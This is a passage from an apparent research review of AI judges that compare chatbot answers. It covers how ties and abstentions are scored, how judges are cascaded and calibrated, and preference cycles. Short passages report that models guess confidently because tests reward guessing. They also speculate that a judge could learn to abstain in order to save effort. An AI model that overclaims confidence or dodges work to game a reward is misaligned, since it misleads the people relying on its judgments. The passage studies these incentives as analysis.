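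The researchers also split the judging into two steps. In the first, the judge model strips out the citations and fills in a fixed form for each answer, listing its conclusion, supporting facts and any missing steps. In the second, it compares the two forms without seeing the original answers. All five judges tested this way, including an open Qwen model, picked the more complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

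Two-step judging also produced ties when they were appropriate. When two complete answers differed only in their citations, GPT-5.5 tied all 400 comparisons, whereas under the plain prompt it had preferred the answer with citations in 371 of them. But the method cost more than five times as much as a single request. The form in the first step also asks the model to list what is missing, so much of the judging may already happen there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of the two steps.

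### What a draw between chatbots means

Most recorded ties come from public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where a user asks two anonymous models the same question and votes for the better answer or a tie. Most leaderboards score the vote like a chess game, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If one model has an Elo rating of 1,300 and the other 1,100, the stronger model's expected score is 0.76. A tie gives it only 0.5, so it loses rating points to the weaker model.

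Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a draw shows anything like this about the models. If a user asks for the capital of France, both models will get it right, even if one is much better at harder questions. The researchers studied about 160,000 votes from three leaderboards, covering ordinary chat, web search and questions about images. Roughly 30% to 40% were draws.

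They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this once with updates after every vote and once with no updates after draws. Ignoring draws improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain came specifically from ignoring draws.

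The gains are small. The largest was for Elo on the image questions, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Random guessing among a win, a loss and a draw would be right about a third of the time, so none of the rating systems was very accurate. Still, the result shows that the draws were not helping, which is surprising because they made up a third or more of the data.

To find out when users vote for a draw, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Most other grades made no clear difference, so these two properties explain only some of the draws. The gap between the models' ratings mattered even less. Draws were about equally common across all gaps except the largest tenth, where they were 4% to 11% less likely.

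Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, appears to find the opposite. Lee looked at pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 non-tie votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among pairs where neither model won more than 60% of the non-tie votes. Across all pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's margin was −0.575, so closely matched models tied more often.

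Both findings can hold because Lee compares pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues try to explain single votes. Suppose half of all questions are easy and end in a draw 60% of the time, whichever models answer. On the other half, closely matched models draw 20% of the time and unequal models 10%. Overall, closely matched models then draw 40% of the time and unequal ones 35%. With enough votes, we could tell from the draw rate which models are closely matched, but the question would predict whether any single vote is a draw much better than the models' ratings would.

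This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the tie rate in Lee's data nearly doubled for close pairs. Lee's pairs also included many mismatches, and in the median pair the stronger model won about 82% of the votes that had a winner. If such mismatches were rarer in the newer data that Tang and colleagues used, closeness would have had less chance to affect the tie rate. The two studies may also define a tie differently, because Chatbot Arena has had a separate button for "both are bad". A user who presses it is rejecting both answers rather than calling two good ones equal.

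### How to count a tie

A developer who ranks models has to decide how to score ties, and that decision can change the result. Suppose model A wins 42 of 100 comparisons with model B, loses 28 and ties 30.

| Treatment of ties | A's share of the points | Bradley-Terry gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 42 of 70 (60%) | 0.41 |
| Half a win for each model | 57 of 100 (57%) | 0.28 |
| A loss for A | 42 of 100 (42%) | −0.32 |

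Dropping ties assumes that they are uninformative about the gap between the models, which fits what Tang and colleagues found, whereas counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are equal. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) counts ties as half-wins when comparing language-model judges with people. It also adds half a win in each direction to every pair of systems, so that a system that won all its comparisons doesn't get an infinite score.

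Counting ties as losses for A suits some decisions. For example, if A is a new model that costs twice as much as B, the developer may want to switch to A only if users notice an improvement, and a tie means they didn't.

Lee applied all three treatments to the Chatbot Arena votes. For a closely matched pair (at the 10th percentile), the winner's share was 13.3 points above an even split with ties dropped, 10.5 with each tie counted as half a win, and 9.3 with ties counted against one of the models. Lee estimates that a developer would need 186, 300 and 385 judgments, respectively, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Lee concludes that dropping ties is the most optimistic treatment.

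Much of the increase from 186 to 300, though, is because 186 counts only votes with a winner, while 300 also includes ties. In the example with models A and B, the developer needs about 263 votes with a winner under Lee's rule of thumb, which means collecting about 375 in total because 30% of votes are ties. Counting ties as half a win also takes about 375 votes, provided the calculation accounts for ties reducing the variance of the scores. Dropping ties makes the difference between the models look bigger without reducing the total number of votes needed to detect it.

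In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) choose the best of several answers in a knockout tournament, where language-model judges vote on each match. A judge may answer "no preference", which counts for neither side, because Guan and Du expect that forcing a choice between equally good or equally bad answers would add noise. But when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, Guan and Du give that vote to one of the two at random.

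The random pick brings back some of the noise that the "no preference" option removes. Suppose two of five judges prefer answer A, one prefers B, and two reverse their verdicts. If the reversals count as ties, A wins by two votes to one. If a coin flip decides each reversal, both go to B a quarter of the time, and B wins by three votes to two. A knockout tournament may eliminate an answer after a single match, so the random picks have little chance to even out.

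A win rate can mislead without the tie rate next to it, however the developer treats ties. Suppose model A wins 6 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 4 and ties the other 990. If the developer drops the ties, A's win rate is 60%, the same as for a model that wins 600 and loses 400. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 50.1%, which is much closer to what a user would notice.

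## When the judge may decline

A judge who can't look up which of two medicine doses is correct should abstain rather than declare a tie. A tie would mean the two answers are equally good, which is almost certainly false, whereas an abstention leaves their order open. If training on ties pushes the scores of the two answers closer together, as it did in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a developer who stores abstentions as ties would train the reward model to score a correct dose and a wrong one the same.

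Abstaining isn't free, though, because the developer pays for a judgment and doesn't get one.

### When declining beats guessing

In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that recognises printed characters should refuse to name one. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d. A judge whose chance of being right is p can expect to pay 1 − p if it answers and d if it abstains. It should answer only when 1 − p is no larger than d, which gives Chow's rule:

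p ≥ 1 − d

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, d is 0.2, and the judge should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. With two options, a coin flip is right half the time, so a judge should never abstain if d is above 0.5.

When a judge may decline, its coverage is the share of pairs it judges, and its error rate is the share of those judgments that are wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of 60 easy pairs and on 55% of 40 hard ones.

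| | Pairs judged | Correct | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge must answer every pair | 100 | 57 + 22 = 79 | 79% | 21 |
| Judge abstains on the hard pairs | 60 | 57 | 95% | 3 + 40d |

Abstaining gives a lower total loss if d is below 0.45, as Chow's rule predicts for pairs the judge gets right 55% of the time. The gain depends entirely on the judge identifying which pairs are hard. If it abstained on 40 pairs at random, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 79%.

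A developer may not know d in advance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train a model to state its confidence with each answer, so that the developer can choose the threshold later. One version of the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that 1 or 0 and the stated confidence. The model loses 0.81 points for a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence but only 0.01 for one stated with 10%, so it does best by stating its true chance of being right. The method is meant for models that answer questions, and training a judge this way would require pairs for which the developer already knows the better answer.

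### Passing hard pairs to a stronger judge

A pair that one judge declines can go to another. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of three language-model judges, starting with a cheap one, Mistral 7B, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge rules on a pair only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the pair on. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

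The researchers set the thresholds using a few hundred pairs that people have already judged. They start with a threshold close to 1 and gradually lower it. At each step they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above the threshold, and calculate how high its true disagreement rate could plausibly be. For example, if a judge disagrees on 10 of 100 pairs, its true rate could be as high as about 15%. They stop lowering the threshold before this upper limit exceeds the rate the developer allows.

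The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the developer asks for 85% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of failure, there is at least a 90% chance that the system will agree with the human majority on at least 85% of the pairs it judges. The table shows how several methods did with that target on Chatbot Arena conversations, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
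|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with its confidence taken at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a threshold that just met the target on the human-judged pairs | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, with thresholds that allow for chance | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Using the judge's confidence without correcting it means applying Chow's rule to an overconfident judge. Its confidence was at least 85% on nearly every pair, so it hardly ever abstained. To get better estimates, Jung and colleagues show the model a few examples of one person's preferences and ask for a verdict. They repeat this with examples from other people and average the probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to 10.

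Averaging over five simulated people made the chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every pair. With one simulated person, the chain cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 Turbo and still judged 60.9% of the pairs.

The guarantee assumes that the human-judged pairs resemble the pairs the system will judge later, and that the judge disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. Jung and colleagues tested the first assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs. A policy in training is probably a harder case, because its answers keep changing and drift towards whatever the judge rewards. The guarantee also covers only average agreement with people, who can themselves be wrong. A system could reach 85% overall while agreeing with people on 95% of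 casual chats and 60% of legal questions.

Escalation corrects errors only if the stronger judge is right where the cheaper one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When one of them, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer on a graded scale, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. Unrelated errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Chains that started with a decision model often matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost. But with the vendors' cheaper models as the fallback, no chain beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

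This doesn't contradict the results of *Trust or Escalate*, because the system there could abstain at the end of the chain, while Rao and Callison-Burch wanted a verdict on every case. Passing cases along the chain saved money in both studies, but most of the extra reliability in *Trust or Escalate* came from leaving more than a third of the pairs unjudged.

### The pairs that go missing

Abstention can leave a judge with pairs that people agree on more than they would in a random sample. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments for each of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs. On pairs the system judged, an average of 90.2% of people sided with the majority, compared with 81.5% on pairs it declined. With only three people, the share can't fall below 67%, so the difference is substantial. Length differences and word overlap were about the same in both groups, which suggests that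 the system was responding to how debatable a pair was rather than to something superficial.

A good abstention rule should behave that way, but the high accuracy on the remaining pairs doesn't extend to the pairs the rule removed. Abstention can also hide a real difference between two models. Suppose a developer compares models X and Y on the 100 pairs from the earlier example. On the 60 easy pairs, each model gives the better answer 30 times. On the 40 hard pairs, Y gives the better answer 28 times, so Y is better on 58 of the 100 pairs overall.

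| | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True result | 42 | 58 | 58% |
| Judge abstains on hard pairs | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Judge must answer every pair | 49 | 51 | 51% |

Forcing the judge to answer barely helps, because its verdicts on the hard pairs are only slightly better than chance. With thousands of pairs, the small lead these verdicts produce would become detectable, while the abstaining judge would keep reporting a draw. But abstentions show the developer which 40 pairs need an expert. With a forced judge, the developer would need to record its confidence to find them.

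A developer who allows abstention should report coverage by topic as well as overall. If a judge declines most medical questions, 95% accuracy overall is little evidence that it judges medical answers well.

### Judges that take a side anyway

All of this assumes that a judge abstains when it should. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this assumption in fact-checking, where a judge reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, or answers "conflicting" or "not enough information". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three older models voted "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

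The main test used four newer models as judges, with 150 claims labeled "conflicting" and 35 labeled as lacking evidence. The judges received the dataset's own evidence, so a failed search can't explain their mistakes. The table shows how often each judge chose "supports" or "refutes" when the label was neither.

| Judge | Conflicting claims | Conflicting claims, minimal prompt | Claims without enough evidence |
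|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The main prompt explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", gave three examples, and told the judge not to turn such cases into "refutes". The minimal prompt only named the four verdicts and described each in a few words. Under the minimal prompt, every judge took a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims. Under the main prompt, judges took a side less often and also used the "conflicting" label wrongly less often, so the improvement didn't come from calling everything conflicting. Zhao and colleagues' strict instructions about ties worked less well, because they made judges tie on pairs that people could tell apart.

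Xu then asked each judge, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained real support for the claim and real evidence against it. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Both rarely reported a conflict on claims where they had correctly taken a side (7.5% and 11.6%), so they weren't just agreeing with the question. The other two judges often missed conflicts they had reported earlier, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

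Both models could therefore identify many of these conflicts when a question pointed them out. It is less clear whether they did so while choosing a verdict. In a further test, the judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then wrongly took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but wrongly called 11 more clear claims conflicting. gpt-oss-120b had a net improvement of 14 claims and didn't wrongly call more clear claims conflicting, while Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

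A confidence threshold wouldn't have caught most of these errors. The older panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it took a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly took a side on a clear one. Chow's rule applies when one answer is right and the judge isn't sure which. On a conflicting claim, neither side is right, but a judge can still be confident about which side has more evidence. There is also no right choice between the vaccine explanations for a child and a medical student, so even a stronger judge couldn't rank them.

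Voting can also override abstentions. In 13 of 27 cases where the older panel wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, one of its three members had declined to do so and was outvoted. When Xu let a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict, the panel took a side on 10% of conflicting claims instead of 18.7%, but its accuracy on clear claims fell from 78% to 67%.

The main weakness of the study is its labels. Two people reviewing 20 of the claims agreed on only 10 when choosing among five categories. One would have kept the "conflicting" label on three claims and the other on two, with no claim in common. Calling the mask claim refuted also seems defensible, since the qualification concerns only a small group of patients. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable verdicts. The figures for gpt-oss-120b also depended on which company ran the model. Given the same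 prompt, two providers returned the same verdict on only 78% of claims. Checking a claim against evidence also differs from comparing two chatbot answers, so the rates may not carry over to AI feedback.

### What happens when judges get an N/A option

Two other studies gave judges an explicit option to decline when scoring outputs. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models grade answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then removed something the judge needed, for example by replacing the image with a black one, and checked whether the grade fell. In a follow-up, three of the judges could answer "N/A" instead of giving a grade. The table shows how often they did.

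| What the judge was missing | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL 8B | LLaVA-Critic 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| The question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Both | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Nothing essential | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The judges hardly ever declined after harmless changes, such as a slight alteration to the image (last row). GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL usually declined when both the question and the image were missing. But when GPT-5 mini had the question and couldn't see the image, it still graded 91% of answers. In one example from the main experiment, a judge praised an answer's arithmetic without checking whether the numbers came from the picture.

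The remaining grades didn't improve overall. Lee and colleagues measure how far a judge lowers its grade when something essential is missing, on a scale from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a drop to the minimum). For missing images and questions, GPT-5 mini's average fell from 0.22 without the N/A option to 0.15 with it, and Qwen3-VL's from 0.38 to 0.18.

Much of this drop may be a selection effect. A judge that detects the missing question would probably give a low grade if it had to grade, so when it can decline, the remaining grades come mostly from cases where it missed the problem. The measure also gives no credit for declining, even when declining is correct. With both the question and the image missing, GPT-5 mini scored 0.34 when it had to give a grade. If each N/A counted as a full success, its score with the option would be about 0.89. With only the image missing, the same calculation raises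 its score from 0.11 to only 0.20, because it rarely declined. The option was therefore useful when judges detected the problem, but it did little to help them detect it.

In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, judges applied lists of criteria to essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Each judge that could abstain did so only 12 to 36 times on roughly 3,400 judgments with graded scales. Most of these abstentions concerned whether a dialogue system "is able to recover from errors that it makes", a criterion that often didn't apply because the system had made no errors. Human raters also answered N/A in 23% of their ratings on this criterion.

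Jev abstained on this criterion for much the same dialogues as people did. It declined all seven dialogues where at least two of the five raters had answered N/A, but only three of the ten where none had. It answered "No" on the remaining eight dialogues and was wrong every time. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, answered seven dialogues and was also wrong on all of them. These samples are tiny, and the human label may partly explain the errors. It averages only the raters who gave a grade, presumably because they had seen an error, so it measures something slightly different from the written criterion. Still, the judgments left after abstention were clearly not reliable.

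No judge chose "cannot assess" in 1,225 yes-or-no judgments. The wording may explain part of the contrast with the graded scales, where the option also covered "not applicable" criteria. But the yes-or-no tasks came from different datasets and had different instructions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the wording.

### Why judges rarely decline

The prompt is the best-supported explanation. Xu changed only the instructions, and with the detailed version, judges took a side on conflicting claims 15 to 38 percentage points less often. In their prompt, Rao and Callison-Burch warned language-model judges against choosing N/A if they were uncertain but had some evidence. Abstentions in that study may therefore have been rare partly because the judges were following instructions, though the researchers didn't test a version without the warning.

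Training may also discourage abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. In Chow's terms, an abstention is penalised as heavily as an error, so d is 1 and the model should always answer. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains, and developers who train for high scores will favour the guesser. In one of their examples, a model asked for Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

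Kalai and colleagues write about models that answer questions, so extending their argument to judges is conjecture. The extension is plausible because developers often test judges by how often they match a human label of A or B, and an abstention never matches. Xu notes that the argument would explain why judges underuse both "conflicting" and "not enough information", but didn't test it. People's preferences could have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human judges often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. A direct test would train two copies of the same judge, one scored by plain accuracy and the other with a penalty for errors, and compare how often they abstain on the same pairs.

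A general reluctance to give neutral answers can't be the full explanation. The models that Mahajan and colleagues tested were often neutral about abstract values, and GPT-5 mini declined readily when the question and image were both missing. Judges seem more likely to abstain when information is obviously missing or the topic calls for caution than when they have to work out that the evidence is inconclusive. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar pattern with lists of preferences.

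Kalai and colleagues propose removing the incentive to guess by stating a confidence target in the test's instructions and penalising errors accordingly. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a suitable penalty for a target of t is t/(1 − t) points per error. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A judge with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. If its chance were 90%, it should answer, because it would gain 0.6 points on average.

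Too high a penalty creates the opposite problem, because a judge can avoid all errors by always abstaining. A judge might also abstain to save effort, as Krosnick suspected survey respondents of doing. Suppose a language model has a 60% chance of being right after a quick look at a pair and a 90% chance after long reasoning. With a 3-point penalty for errors, judging after long reasoning earns an average of 0.6 points more than abstaining. If training also deducts more than 0.6 points for the extra length, the judge scores highest by taking a quick look and abstaining, even though it could have judged the pair well.

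This risk is also conjecture for language models. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, judges almost never declined when they had all the information they needed, but nothing in the set-up rewarded them for saving effort. A developer could check for it by mixing in pairs that the judge is known to get right when it has to answer. If the judge starts declining those pairs, the developer is losing good judgments by letting it decline. A second set of pairs, with essential information removed, would show whether the judge still declines when it should.

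## How formats create or hide cycles

A judge forced to choose between two answers when it would otherwise abstain may also contradict itself. Suppose it picks answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each choice may look reasonable alone, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking of the three answers agrees with all of them.

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't reproduce a cycle in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to these three verdicts alone, all three answers get the same score because each has one win and one loss. They would also get equal scores if the judge had declared three ties.

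### One triple in four

Suppose A, B and C are equally good, and a judge who must choose decides each comparison by flipping a fair coin. The three comparisons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely outcomes. Six of these match the six possible rankings of the answers, in which one answer wins twice, another once and the last never. In the other two, each answer wins once, so the verdicts form a cycle. A judge with no preferences therefore produces a cycle in one triple out of four on average. Eight answers contain 56 triples, so coin flips would produce an average of 14 cycles.

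A judge with real preferences also produces some cycles by chance. If A is better than B by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and B is better than C by 1, the model gives about a 13% chance of a cycle. If both gaps are 2, the chance is about 3%.

According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), counting cycles to test a judge's reliability goes back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for three language models that compared long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The study seems to leave out some triples that could not have formed a cycle, so a judge choosing at random would have a rate above 25%. All three models had much lower rates, but the rates don't show how many of the cycles came from chance.

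Repeating the comparisons can help show whether a cycle is due to chance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test for models that judge which of two moral principles is worse to violate. A model passes the strict version if some ranking exists that its choices follow at least 90% of the time on every pair. The looser version requires only 50%. A model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in nine runs out of ten, fails both versions. Chance is a poor explanation for its cycle, because a model choosing at random would split every pair about evenly.

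### Ties that do not add up to a ranking

A tie option lets the judge avoid choosing at random between responses it can't tell apart, but its verdicts may still not form a complete ranking. Suppose responses A, B and C have true qualities of 8.0, 7.4 and 6.8, and the judge can detect only differences of 1 or more. It ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C.

Suppose a judge calls A and B a tie, calls B and C a tie, but prefers A to C. These verdicts are consistent if a tie means "too close to tell". They would be contradictory if a tie meant "exactly equal", because two answers that both equal B must equal each other. The mathematician R. Duncan Luce described this kind of pattern in 1956 and called it a semiorder. Unlike a cycle, it can be represented by giving each answer one score and counting small gaps between scores as ties.

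A forced choice can turn the same three answers into a cycle. The judge still prefers A to C, but it now picks at random in each of the other two pairs. One time in four, it picks B over A and C over B, which completes a cycle. Three equal answers would produce cycles at the same rate.

Many studies of "non-transitivity" count semiorder patterns together with cycles, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that a judge's preferences often form cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) counts only true cycles and divides by the number of triples.

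### When the criterion changes between pairs

Some cycles come from a rule the judge applies consistently, not from chance. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate of two answers, or the more readable one if they are about equally accurate. B is slightly less accurate than A but more readable, and C is slightly less accurate than B but more readable still. The judge therefore prefers B to A and C to B. But the two small losses of accuracy add up to a large one between A and C, so the judge prefers A to C.

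*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge that prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Answer | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness, so a judge who prefers whichever wins on more criteria will produce a cycle. A cycle can also appear when a developer pools several people's votes. If three judges each care about a different one of these criteria and nothing else, each has a consistent ranking, but their majority verdicts form a cycle.

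A tie option doesn't remove such cycles, because the judge sees a winner in every pair. Repeating the comparisons gives the same cycle. The judge hasn't obviously made a mistake, either, since each verdict follows from a sensible rule. But a developer who wants one score per answer has to decide how much each criterion counts. Asking judges to grade the criteria separately would at least provide the information for that decision.

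### Are people more consistent when they can defer?

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1957 remark by Luce and Raiffa that people often produce cycles when they force themselves to choose between options they can't compare. The researchers ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews to test whether people choose more consistently when they aren't forced to choose.

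Participants saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different features. One group had to pick a headset from every menu. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each participant and asked for a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second. Those who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

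A participant counted as inconsistent if they chose headset X from one menu when Y was available, and Y from another when X was available. The researchers also looked for longer cycles, but in their main analysis everyone with a longer cycle also had a simple reversal of this kind. The table shows the share of participants with no such reversal.

| Analysis | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
|---|---|---|
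| Main text | 57% (73 of 128) | 71% (109 of 154) |
| Supplement, with fewer exclusions | 56% (73 of 130) | 72% (155 of 215) |

The main text excludes a few people whose choices looked random and 58 who deferred even when the menu contained only one headset. The *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (2022) includes them, and the result hardly changes. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance when the two experiments are combined, but neither experiment is conclusive alone in the main analysis.

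Deferring could produce this gap without improving anyone's choices, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on almost half of their menus. To allow for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus. Almost none of the simulated people in the forced group were consistent, but nearly 10% of those in the free group were. Subtracting these shares from those of the real participants leaves 57.0% for the forced group and 60.9% for the free group.

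The gap therefore shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4, and a 4-point gap could easily be chance with groups of this size. Most of the benefit may have come from removing hard choices rather than improving the remaining ones.

Among the third of participants who scored as most indecisive on a personality questionnaire, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer. Among the most decisive third, the shares were 70% and 72%. Forcing indecisive people to choose may make them contradict themselves, but the results would also fit if those free to defer had skipped the menus on which they would have contradicted themselves.

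The experiments also give a reason to force a choice. With each new menu, the odds that someone in the forced group made an inconsistent choice fell by about 5%, while the free group showed no clear improvement. Leaving out everyone's first five decisions narrowed the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. Having to choose may have helped people work out what they wanted. A developer could give new judges a practice batch and discard those labels.

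A third experiment comes closest to judging AI outputs in pairs, because participants saw two lotteries at a time. Only 21% of those forced to choose and 27% of those free to defer avoided cycles, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the group free to defer, 38% of people who deferred at least once had no cycles, compared with 20% of those who never deferred. But participants chose whether to defer, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

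### Separating indifference from indecision

Someone who defers might be indifferent or unable to decide, and a single choice from each menu can't reliably separate the two. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, addresses this by letting people choose several options at once. In an earlier version of the study, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), 282 people saw 50 menus of gift-card bundles worth £20 each. Half had to choose at least one bundle from each menu, and the rest could also defer at a small cost.

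The rewards gave people a reason to answer honestly. If someone had chosen every bundle on the menu drawn at the end, they received one of them at random. An indifferent person loses nothing this way, but anyone with a favourite risks getting something worse. Someone who can't decide may be willing to pay a little to postpone the choice.

An undecided person might also choose both bundles because they can't rule out either. Their other choices can help distinguish this from indifference. If the person finds two bundles equally good, any third bundle that beats one must also beat the other, so if a third bundle beats only one, the person was not indifferent between the first two.

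Gerasimou tested how closely each person's choices fitted three models, one in which people can rank everything (with ties) and two in which they can't compare some options. The first model gave the best fit for 33% of people, and the other two for 22%. None of the models fitted the remaining 45% or so well, so the method can't classify everyone. In the earlier version of the paper, nearly two thirds of the people best fitted by the two models with options they can't compare showed indifference and indecision as separate patterns.

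In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people who couldn't defer the choice chose both bundles on 16% of the menus with two options. A forced choice would have recorded a winner each time. The method would be hard to copy for AI feedback because a judge doesn't get to keep the better chatbot answer and so loses nothing by marking both.

### How often language-model judges go round in circles

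In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistent verdicts among sets of three answers to the same question from AlpacaEval, an 805-question chatbot benchmark. The two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, each compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities each judge gave to each answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, then checked whether the three verdicts on each question were consistent.

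Their count includes true cycles, semiorder patterns and mixed cases, such as when A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie. When they repeated the count without the margin for ties, exact ties were extremely rare, so nearly all the remaining violations must be true cycles. The table shows the share of questions with a violation for four sets of three chatbots.

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with margin | GPT-4 Turbo, no margin | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with margin | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no margin |
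|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One far ahead, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

True cycles were therefore rare, even for chatbots of similar quality, and most violations involved ties. GPT-4 Turbo had more true cycles and more violations involving ties when the chatbots were closer in quality.

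GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception, with many violations under the margin but about as few true cycles as the stronger judge. It mostly picked answers by their position, so averaging over both orders put many results near 50%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the tiny remaining differences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because length ranks all the answers. A judge can therefore have a low cycle rate even if its choices depend little on quality.

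The researchers argue that position bias isn't the only cause of violations, because GPT-4 Turbo also had some on questions where swapping the answers never changed its preference. The evidence for this is thin for the close chatbots, with one violation on 217 such questions, compared with 67 on the other 588. When the judge explained its reasoning first, it was less sensitive to answer order, but total violations rose from 68 to 153.

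They tested the three close chatbots again, also allowing the judge to declare a tie. The table gives the number of questions with a violation.

| Prompt | With margin | No margin |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, then choose | 153 | 47 |
| Explain, then choose or declare a tie | 144 | 92 |
| Explain using a checklist, then choose | 177 | 52 |
| Explain using a checklist, then choose or declare a tie | 193 | 139 |

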